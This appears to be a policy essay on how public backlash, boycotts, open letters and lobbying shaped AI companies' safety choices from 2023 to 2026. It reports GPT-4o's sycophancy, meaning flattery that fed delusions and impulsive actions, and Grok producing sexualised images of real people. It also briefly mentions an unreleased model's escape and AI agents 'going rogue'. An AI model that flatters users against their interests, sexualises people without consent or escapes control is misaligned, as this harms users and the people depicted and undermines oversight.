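On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the model began to agree with almost anything people told it. Users posted screenshots of it praising terrible ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It acknowledged that such behaviour could harm users' mental health and lead them to rely too heavily on the model emotionally.

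A few expert testers had told OpenAI before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI had no specific launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. The screenshots therefore informed managers as well as putting pressure on them. Reversing the update was also easy, because the previous version was ready to use and few people wanted to keep the new one.

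OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time, with no notice period, as the programmer Willison (2025) pointed out. By then, more was known about the risks of flattery. In June the *New York Times* had described people whose delusions ChatGPT had encouraged, and the article prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy. In OpenAI's tests designed to provoke flattery, the share of sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% with GPT-5.

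Many users were furious when OpenAI removed GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, whose writer said that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression and had a warmth that felt human. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that some people cancelled their subscriptions. On 8 August, Altman promised on Reddit to restore the model for Plus subscribers. Four days later it was a default option for all paying users, VentureBeat reported, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again.

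Altman said OpenAI had "for sure underestimated" how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. OpenAI (2026) later added that some subscribers had needed more time to adapt tasks such as creative brainstorming. Neither explanation involved safety. Altman did write that weekend that OpenAI didn't want its models to reinforce delusions in fragile users, but he still restored GPT-4o.

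The protesters kept GPT-4o, an older and more flattering model, in use, which made ChatGPT less cautious but did not speed up development. But there was also a safety argument for withdrawing the model more slowly, because losing it suddenly could have distressed the people most attached to it.

Concern about GPT-4o grew after its return. On 26 August, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI. Raine, who was 16, had killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In September, OpenAI began sending emotionally sensitive conversations to more careful models, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Some users complained about this too.

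OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with 15 days' notice. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), the company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. That figure understates the model's popularity, because only paying customers could choose it. If 5% of users paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose the model.

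Users protested again, but this time OpenAI did not restore GPT-4o. Fewer people depended on it, and they had had six months to prepare. OpenAI also faced several lawsuits over the model by then, which may have influenced the decision, although the company did not give them as a reason. Developers could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

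### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was already using Claude for intelligence analysis and planning when its dispute with Anthropic began. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

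Amodei refused two days later. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) argues that current models are too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human. On surveillance, he objected that the law permits too much. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A contract that allowed every lawful use would therefore allow this surveillance.

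Amodei also said that the department had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label no American company had ever received, and to invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its restrictions. He pointed out that the first threat implied that Claude was a danger to national security, while the second implied that it was essential to it.

On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth formally designated the company a risk on 3 March, and three days later his department ordered staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation letter covered only the use of Claude directly in the department's contracts. But Hegseth had also announced a broader ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

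Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation before its stock market listing, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic still kept both restrictions. Baron and Diermeier's model could explain this if giving in would have lost Anthropic the trust of its staff and other customers. Amodei had also published his refusal, so a reversal would have been humiliating. Consumers applauded the refusal only afterwards, so their support cannot have caused it, though it may have made it easier to maintain.

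Publicity may also have made the government's punishment harsher. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked most of the measures. She noted that the department had cited Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press" in its own records as a reason for the designation. If that was the real reason, a quiet refusal might have led only to a cancelled contract.

The courts have since disagreed, partly because Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. On 27 August, Lin struck down one of the designations, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, but she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). A week later, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist (Curi, 2026, *Top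 Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's argument that a heavily restricted model might shut down during a military operation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In late November, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably do so, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products by then.

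### The campaign to quit ChatGPT

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after the government turned against Anthropic. Altman had publicly supported Anthropic's restrictions, so many people thought he had taken advantage of a competitor's principles.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. The contract was looser, permitting "all lawful purposes" and prohibiting the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or policy required human control. OpenAI argued that its technical safeguards would compensate for the looser terms, because the models would run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's safety systems active and its own security-cleared staff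 involved.

The QuitGPT boycott campaign began before the Pentagon deal, after Greg Brockman and his wife each gave $12.5 million to a pro-Trump political group. It had collected about 17,000 pledges when TechRadar published *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. After the Pentagon deal, it claimed 1.5 million participants by 2 March, according to Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (2026). It later claimed 2.5 million, and then 4.5 million in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with psstpsst.

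These numbers are poor evidence of lost customers. The 2.5 million included people who had only promised to leave or shared a post about the boycott, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. Even if all 2.5 million had left, ChatGPT would have lost less than 0.3% of its 900 million weekly users.

App data is more useful. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated these changes from the day before, which Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, published:

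| Measure | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February | Sunday 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, US downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT, US daily users | – | −13% | −5% |
| Claude, US downloads | +37% | +51% | – |
| Claude, US daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |
| Claude, in-app subscription revenue | +28% | +25% | – |

Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on Saturday as on Friday. Claude's downloads roughly doubled over two days, and its subscription revenue rose by 60%. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, and on 2 March it passed ChatGPT in US downloads for the first time.

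Part of the fall in ChatGPT's use was the usual weekend drop, because many people use it for work. Its daily users in America were only 2% below the previous week's level, although visits to its website were down 17%. Claude's rise had also started before Amodei's refusal. It ranked 124th in Apple's App Store on 28 January and had climbed most of the way to the top by 22 February. Even after the surge, ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's.

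The wave of ChatGPT uninstalls had largely passed by April. In March, uninstalls were 413% higher than a year earlier, but in April they were only 132% higher, according to Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026). Monthly users had also grown, by 168% according to Feedbagel's *ChatGPT growth slows as uninstalls surge ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*. If that figure applies to the year to April, the average user was about 13% less likely to uninstall the app than a year before.

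These figures don't measure OpenAI's lost revenue, because uninstalling an app doesn't cancel a subscription and some people who left in March may have stayed away. OpenAI also had other problems, having missed its target of a billion weekly users at the end of 2025, two months before the Pentagon deal.

### What OpenAI changed in its contract

OpenAI announced new contract wording on 2 March, three days after the deal. Under the new wording, the Pentagon would not intentionally use OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement to use them. Altman wrote in an internal memo that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026).

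In a post on X cited by Nolan, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote that the surveillance wording was a significant improvement but did not address autonomous weapons. The word "intentionally" could also allow surveillance that the department describes as accidental. The Intercept (2026) said OpenAI's confusing statements that week raised further doubts, and Tech Policy Press wanted more of the contract made public. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026), the two sides had reportedly not signed the amendment as of 3 March. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI cannot control Pentagon AI use, says Altman* (2026) reported that Altman told staff the same day they had no say over military operations.

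Employees also pressed OpenAI to change the contract. Many had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and one researcher's post saying the deal wasn't worth it drew nearly 500,000 views. The amendment's content suggests that staff and legal experts had more influence than the boycotters. It covered commercially purchased data, which Anthropic had reportedly raised in its own negotiations, but did not address political donations, QuitGPT's original complaint. The uninstalls probably made OpenAI respond faster, since three days is very quick for a change to a military contract.

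The boycott did nothing obvious to slow AI development, since many of the people who left ChatGPT switched to Claude.

### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, analysed a sample and estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

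Women who had found altered photographs of themselves made by Grok demanded that xAI stop producing such images, as did politicians and campaigners. Many of the people in the pictures had never used Grok. But a large number of its users had asked for the images, so xAI would not necessarily please its customers by refusing to make them.

On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, but people could still make images for free in Grok's separate app. The British prime minister's office called the change insulting to victims because it turned the ability to make such images into a premium service. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced another on 14 January.

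Later that day X said that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. X also said it would stop people from generating such images in places where the images were illegal.

Pressure from regulators is the most likely cause of the January restrictions. A company mainly worried about offended users would have little reason to vary its rules by local law. xAI had also kept a "spicy" mode for making sexualised images and videos after campaign groups asked American regulators to investigate it in August 2025. Users and victims were still essential, because they made the scandal too large for governments to ignore, as Culpepper's theory would predict.

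The restrictions worked poorly at first. In the days after the announcement, Reuters reporters asked Grok to alter photographs of themselves and colleagues, often telling it that the person had not agreed. Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 requests, and to 29 of 43 in late January. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January, after the worst of the outcry had passed.

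### Features people enjoy and harms they can see

The table measures response time from the event that started each dispute. For Grok, the count starts on 29 December, the first day covered by the campaign group's estimate.

| Dispute | Main demand | Days to a response | Direction | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Stop the flattery | 3 | More cautious | OpenAI did not bring the update back |
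| GPT-4o's removal, August 2025 | Restore the model | 1 | Less cautious | Six months |
| Claude's military restrictions, February 2026 | Allow any lawful use | 2 (refusal) | No change | Anthropic kept its restrictions and lost the Pentagon's business |
| OpenAI's Pentagon contract, February 2026 | Cancel or tighten it | 3 | More cautious on surveillance | Outsiders cannot check compliance |
| Grok's images, January 2026 | Stop sexualising real people | 11 for a partial limit, 16 for a wider one | More cautious | Grok often still made the images weeks later |

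In August 2025, users defended a feature they enjoyed, much as the theory of platform power would predict. The reactions to the April update and to Grok also suggest that people punish companies for harms they can see. A screenshot of a chatbot praising a dangerous plan is easy to understand, and a woman who finds an altered photograph of herself can see the problem without an expert's help.

The ChatGPT boycott fits this pattern less well, because no customer had seen the Pentagon use ChatGPT to spy on anyone. But the choice was unusually simple, because OpenAI and Anthropic had responded differently to the Pentagon in the same week, and anyone who preferred Anthropic's response could download its app. Customers can apparently react to a harm they cannot see if someone presents them with a clear choice and an alternative is easy to switch to.

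Most safety decisions don't give customers such a choice. Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store four days after Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause development. Many of its new users had probably never heard of the promise, and those who had may have cared more about surveillance. If a lab didn't test whether its chatbot could help with biological weapons, the chatbot would answer ordinary questions as before, so customers would have no reason to complain.

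Customers may also fail to notice when a product harms them. A person who gradually comes to depend on a flattering chatbot may experience the flattery as kindness and demand more of it. The August protesters knew much better than OpenAI what GPT-4o meant to them, but they would have had difficulty judging whether it was distorting their beliefs.

A complaint about a visible fault can lead a company to check for others. After users complained about its April 2025 update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to treat deception and unreliability as possible reasons to block a launch. Few of the users who posted screenshots were asking for tests of deception. If OpenAI has kept its promise, their complaints may have made later models safer in ways most users would never notice.

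## Organised campaigns and open letters

Unlike the people who wanted GPT-4o back, who had no agreed terms, organised campaigners usually write down their demands, so one can compare them with what the company did. Since 2023 these demands have ranged from halting the training of the most advanced models, which every lab ignored, to removing some clauses from OpenAI's paperwork, which the company did in six days.

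### The 2023 letter asking for a pause

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The signers wanted the pause to include every important developer and to be verifiable by outsiders, and they wanted governments to impose it if the labs did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

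No lab paused. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but that was already the plan. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4, and in July Musk launched xAI.

The signers had little to withhold from the labs, since most did not work for one and they were not threatening a boycott. A pause would also have affected the labs unequally. OpenAI was the only company that had released a model as powerful as GPT-4, so its competitors could have kept training until they caught up while OpenAI paused. Bill Gates, who did not sign, doubted that asking one group to pause would solve the problem.

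The letter may have had more effect on governments. Within months the White House obtained its first voluntary commitments from AI companies, and Britain called an international summit on AI safety. But ChatGPT had already caught politicians' attention, so it is hard to tell how much the letter added.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies made a more modest request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop mechanisms for slowing automated AI research. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that the signers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The signers did not ask their employers to stop anything, and explained that every company faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like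 the labs to voluntarily start designing such mechanisms.

Unlike most of the 2023 signers, these signers could have threatened to resign. But they included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, so the letter partly expressed what some senior managers already wanted. OpenAI paused training in August, three weeks after the letter, but *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) attributed the pause to an unreleased model's escape. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (The Korea Herald, 2026) connected a second pause, in September, with reports of AI agents going rogue. The letter may have made the pauses easier to announce, but there is no good evidence that it caused them.

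### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had refused, thought he had given up about 85% of his family's wealth.

Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause and that he was embarrassed by it. On 22 May Piper published company documents that made it harder to believe he had not known, including papers with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. By the following day OpenAI was telling former employees that they would keep their shares whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the promise not to criticise the company, except where it had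 made the same promise to them.

OpenAI might have changed the terms for future leavers anyway, since its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company had noticed the problem about a month earlier. But it did not tell the people who had already signed that they were free to speak until after Piper's first article, and then it did so within six days. No regulator had ordered the change. Publicity is therefore the best explanation for how quickly OpenAI released them, although some of the pressure probably came from current employees, who had just learned that their own shares might be at risk.

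OpenAI also had little to lose by conceding. If Altman was right that the company had never used the clause, giving it up neither reduced revenue nor delayed a model. In Baron and Diermeier's terms, profit after meeting the demand was almost the same as before, so even a small threat should have been enough.

It may still have mattered for safety, because former employees are among the few people who can tell the public how a lab makes its decisions. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, asked all the leading labs to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation. Anthropic said in July that it had been removing similar clauses from its standard agreements since 1 June. The following April, Kokotajlo and eleven other former OpenAI employees filed arguments in court against the company's plan to end its nonprofit's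 control. Some might have done so under the old terms, but only by risking their shares.

### The campaign to keep OpenAI under nonprofit control

Under that plan, which OpenAI had announced in December 2024, its business would become a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit would receive shares in it but give up control. Several groups objected. More than 50 California charities and community groups asked the state's attorney general to protect the nonprofit's assets. Not For Private Gain, the campaign that later criticised the final agreement, published an open letter in April 2025 from legal scholars, former OpenAI employees and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The People For AI Coalition appealed to the OpenAI director Adebayo Ogunlesi, an investment banker, with a petition that over 110,000 people supported, according to Sumaina in *Pressure Mounts on OpenAI Member, Ogunlesi, to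 Halt Firm’s Profit-driven Transition*.

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The business would still become a public benefit corporation and would remove the limit on investors' profits. Emma Ruby-Sachs, whose campaign group Ekō belonged to the coalition, called the announcement a welcome step but objected that removing the limit would make executives and investors even richer, Sumaina reported. She wanted a legally enforceable duty to put the mission first.

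The attorneys general of California and Delaware let the restructuring go ahead on 28 October, after OpenAI agreed to conditions, including that its safety committee could halt a release. The nonprofit received about 26% of the shares, worth roughly $130 billion. The campaigners saved the nonprofit's formal control and gained some written safety powers, but did not stop the conversion or keep the limit on profits.

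OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, said the company had changed its plan after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. The attorneys general had far more power over OpenAI than the civic leaders did. California's can sue to protect a charity's assets, and Delaware's can do the same for a charity incorporated there, as OpenAI's nonprofit was. Either could also have cost OpenAI $20 billion just by delaying the restructuring, because SoftBank could halve its planned $40 billion investment if the restructuring was not complete by the end of 2025.

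The petitioners had no comparable leverage. If all 110,000 had been paying $20 a month for ChatGPT and cancelled, OpenAI would have lost about $26 million a year in revenue.

Both attorneys general had also begun looking into the plan by December 2024, before most of the campaigning. California's attorney general regularly imposes conditions on the sale of nonprofit hospitals, though few of those sales attract a global petition. The officials would probably have demanded something from OpenAI even if the public had ignored the plan.

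Publicity may have led the two attorneys general reviewing OpenAI's restructuring to demand more. The coalitions gave them legal arguments and showed them, as elected officials, that voters would support a tough line. In September 2025 the attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the deaths of ChatGPT users, including Adam Raine, whose death had become widely known ten days earlier through his parents' lawsuit. They warned that they expected better safety as they reviewed the restructuring. That publicity may have contributed to the safety conditions in the October agreements. The earlier decision to keep the nonprofit in control owed more to the officials' legal power.

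Some of the opposition came from owners of rival labs that would have gained if OpenAI had found it harder to raise money. Musk was suing to stop the conversion, and Meta had asked California's attorney general to block it.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A company spokesperson defended it as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026), but many of the company's usual allies disagreed.

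Critics of Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill mainly complained that it would make a dangerous model hard to stop. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

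*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) gives the fullest account of the objections. Under the draft, the court would not have to defer to the department or outside evaluators, and it would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The evaluators could certify themselves, and the labs could pay them. Charlie Bullock, who had also criticised OpenAI's Pentagon contract, expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits.

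The draft would also have overridden several state laws on advanced AI and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks. Hashim considered the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, but thought the draft had better provisions on companies' security, models escaping containment and the automation of AI research.

By 19 October Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal government work, had replied to the critics. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reply at length. On 30 November Dario Amodei set out a different approach to legislation. The table compares the two, using *AI* (Parekh, 2026) and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) for Amodei's later proposals.

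| Objection | Cimino in October | Amodei in November |
|---|---|---|
| The bill overrides state laws | Anthropic would rewrite this part and give states a clearer role | Federal law should mainly be a minimum, and states should be free to go further in most areas |
| The government can hardly ever block a model | The courts should apply a meaningful standard, but not one so strict that nobody can use the power; no promise to rewrite | The government could block a release or an internal training run through a defined administrative process |
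| The danger threshold is too high | It was probably time to reconsider it; no new figure | An agency could hold back models that reach set levels of ability without matching safeguards |
| Evaluators need no licence | States should keep a role in setting standards for them | Government agencies, or evaluators they license, would test models |

Cimino probably promised to rewrite the part on state laws mainly because of the publicity. Anthropic had been circulating the draft privately and defended the text when Politico first asked, but it backed down on this point within three days of publication. However, it promised only to change the wording of a proposal.

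The larger change in November is harder to attribute. By then, the Democrats had won both houses of Congress, so a bill that overrode state laws was less likely to pass and Anthropic had less to gain from proposing one. Amodei had also been calling for a slower pace since September. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the five principles as the next steps in his plan for a slower pace.

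Amodei also denied that Anthropic had changed its position. On 7 December he said that he had not read the draft, that his team had gone beyond its task and that the language on state laws was too broad, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). If so, the critics alerted him to a mistake and did not need to pressure him. Mowshowitz was less forgiving, because people who circulate a bill are normally assumed to want what is in it. He thought Anthropic was putting its business interests first, though he accepted that a government could abuse the power to block models. Anthropic had reason to worry about such abuse after its dispute with the Pentagon.

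### Marches, blockades and hunger strikes

Street protesters have asked for much more and received very little. Stop AI, a group that wants to ban artificial general intelligence, has blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in protests since 2024, and police have arrested several of its members. OpenAI's clearest response came in November 2025, when Stop AI warned the company and the police that a co-founder the group had expelled might be violent. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices, and no attack followed.

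In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand that the company stop developing advanced AI. He ended it after about 30 days without a public concession from the company. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London with a narrower demand. They wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that he would stop developing more advanced AI if the other leading companies agreed to do the same. Google DeepMind replied only with a general statement that safety was a priority.

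Hassabis came close to meeting that demand in January 2026, when a journalist in Davos asked whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, and he said he thought so. The protesters may have made journalists more likely to ask the question, but he had long favoured international cooperation. His answer also did not commit Google to pausing unless all its rivals did.

### Campaigns by the industry

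AI companies and their investors run campaigns too, with far more money. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates who favour light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The fund said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its organisers say they want uniform national rules because differing state laws would slow American companies and help China. OpenAI has distanced itself from the fund and describes its executives' donations as personal.

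Meta had put about $65 million into its own political funds by February 2026, also citing inconsistent state laws. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Anthropic explained that its opponents already had vast resources. On these early figures, the two campaigns against stricter state rules had raised more than nine times as much as Anthropic had given to the other side.

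Build American AI, a nonprofit connected to Leading the Future, announced a $10 million television and online advertising campaign in November 2025 to promote a national AI law. Leading the Future also chose Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress, as its first target. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety, but some of the fund's advertisements attacked his past job at the data company Palantir, so voters could turn against him without hearing about the law. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December after weakening it to resemble California's law. The industry's opposition probably contributed to the changes, although she also wanted the two states' rules to match.

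In 2025 OpenAI also sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News. Calvin said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home during dinner with a demand for his private messages about OpenAI, including those to legislators and former employees. Encode had supported Musk's attempt to stop the conversion and was campaigning for a Californian safety law, SB 53. Kwon replied that OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating its critics. Calvin said Encode had no funding from Musk.

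OpenAI could reasonably ask about Musk's role because he was suing the company, but the lawsuit made it harder to justify asking for messages about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, or silence Calvin, who a year later called Anthropic's draft bill infuriating. They may have discouraged smaller groups that could not afford lawyers from speaking out, but the silence of those groups would make them hard to identify.

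### Cage-free eggs and AI models

Some people who want AI companies to be more careful look to animal welfare campaigners, who have been unusually successful at changing companies' conduct. Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds such campaigns, counted about 3,000 new corporate policies on farm animals adopted over roughly a decade. Between 2015 and 2018, campaigners persuaded almost all the largest American and European food retailers and restaurant chains to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens. By 2023, almost 1,000 companies had kept that promise, 88% of those whose deadline had passed.

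Those campaigners divide the work between groups that advise companies politely and groups that threaten protests and bad publicity if companies refuse to change. A company can then make a deal with the polite groups to escape pressure from the others, much as companies did in Baron, Neale and Rao's experiment. Many AI policy organisations do research or advise governments, and a few small groups protest in the street, but fewer have permanent staff who press one company at a time for a specific change.

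The comparison is weaker on cost. Suppose a restaurant chain spends $10 million a year on eggs and cage-free eggs cost 20% more. Switching would cost $2 million a year, so the chain should give in to a campaign that threatens to do more financial harm than that. If an AI lab would lose $1 billion of revenue by delaying a model for three months, campaigners would need to threaten 500 times as much. The lab may also believe that it would lose its place in the industry if it delayed, in which case no realistic boycott would be large enough.

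A lab that gives in to campaigners can also lose ground to its rivals, whereas a restaurant that switches to better eggs rarely loses many customers to one that doesn't. Campaigners could ask all the labs to act together, as they did in 2023, but then each lab can wait for the others. Smaller demands avoid this problem. OpenAI lost no ground to rivals when it released former employees from their promise not to criticise it, and a lab could publish a safety report or let an outsider check its tests without losing much time.

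Campaigners also need demands that a company cannot easily pretend to meet. A promise to test models responsibly is harder to check than a promise to buy cage-free eggs, because it is so vague. Animal welfare groups faced a similar problem when they wanted healthier breeds of chicken before researchers had established which breeds those were, so they asked companies to commit to whichever breeds an independent certifier later approved. AI campaigners could likewise ask a lab to commit to tests that an independent body has yet to write, as long as the lab does not choose the body.

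Another objection is that campaigns can punish the most open company. Tyler Johnston, who had worked on animal welfare campaigns and later founded an AI watchdog, made this argument in *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*. He was responding to advertisements that used lab leaders' warnings about catastrophe to attack the labs' safety policies. Chief executives may stop warning about catastrophe if they expect campaigners to use their words against them, and a lab has less reason to publish an imperfect safety policy if it would get more criticism for that than for having none. He preferred the approach of Mercy for Animals, which publicly praised the restaurant chain Popeyes for a partial improvement so that competitors would see a benefit in doing the same.

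Others disagreed with Johnston. One argued that the public deserves to know that people building AI think it could kill everyone, and may reasonably ask why they are building it. Another thought that AI leaders would keep talking because they wanted to control the debate, and that one group could attack them while another praised them. Johnston answered that extreme protest may make moderate reform look more acceptable, but that attacking the reform does not. In his experience, activists who called cage-free eggs a scam had only made that reform harder to win. The person who had argued for more pressure then withdrew the comment.

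Amodei describes a way to reward good practice without a campaign. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This relies on the shortage of researchers, which also gives staff revolts their power. But recruits have a reason to please their new employer, and Mowshowitz worries that they may exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them.

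Anthropic's experience in October is a partial test of Johnston's fear. Its critics treated it more harshly because it had promised more than its competitors, but Amodei kept talking about the risks and responded six weeks later with more detailed proposals. It is harder to find out whether Anthropic will show its next draft to as many congressional offices, because the public learned about the first one only from a leak.

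## The September 2026 warnings and the promise to slow down

In September 2026 a researcher's resignation post drew more than 100 million views, and four days later the leaders of four large AI labs endorsed slower development. This is the strongest apparent counterexample to the claim that public spectacle favours faster development, because the attention focused on danger and the companies responded by promising more caution. But some of these executives had wanted a slowdown before the post, and endorsing a slowdown is much easier than carrying it out.

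### From one resignation to four endorsements

Jacob Coxon announced on Tuesday 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded measured in the press were frightened in private. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he had left two months before any of his equity would have vested. That made it hard to accuse him of exaggerating the power of Anthropic's models to raise the value of his shares.

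The replies from people who still worked at Anthropic surprised some readers more than the resignation did. Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, as quoted in Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. In *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Axios counted three Anthropic researchers, including Coxon, who had gone public that night.

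Fortune (2026) noted that people more senior than Coxon had given similar warnings at least four times since 2023, and suggested that the difference this time was the post's reach and the political mood. The heads of the labs already knew the argument well, so Coxon probably taught them little about the risk. But they did learn how many people were now willing to listen to it, much as Shell had learned how many German motorists would buy their petrol elsewhere.

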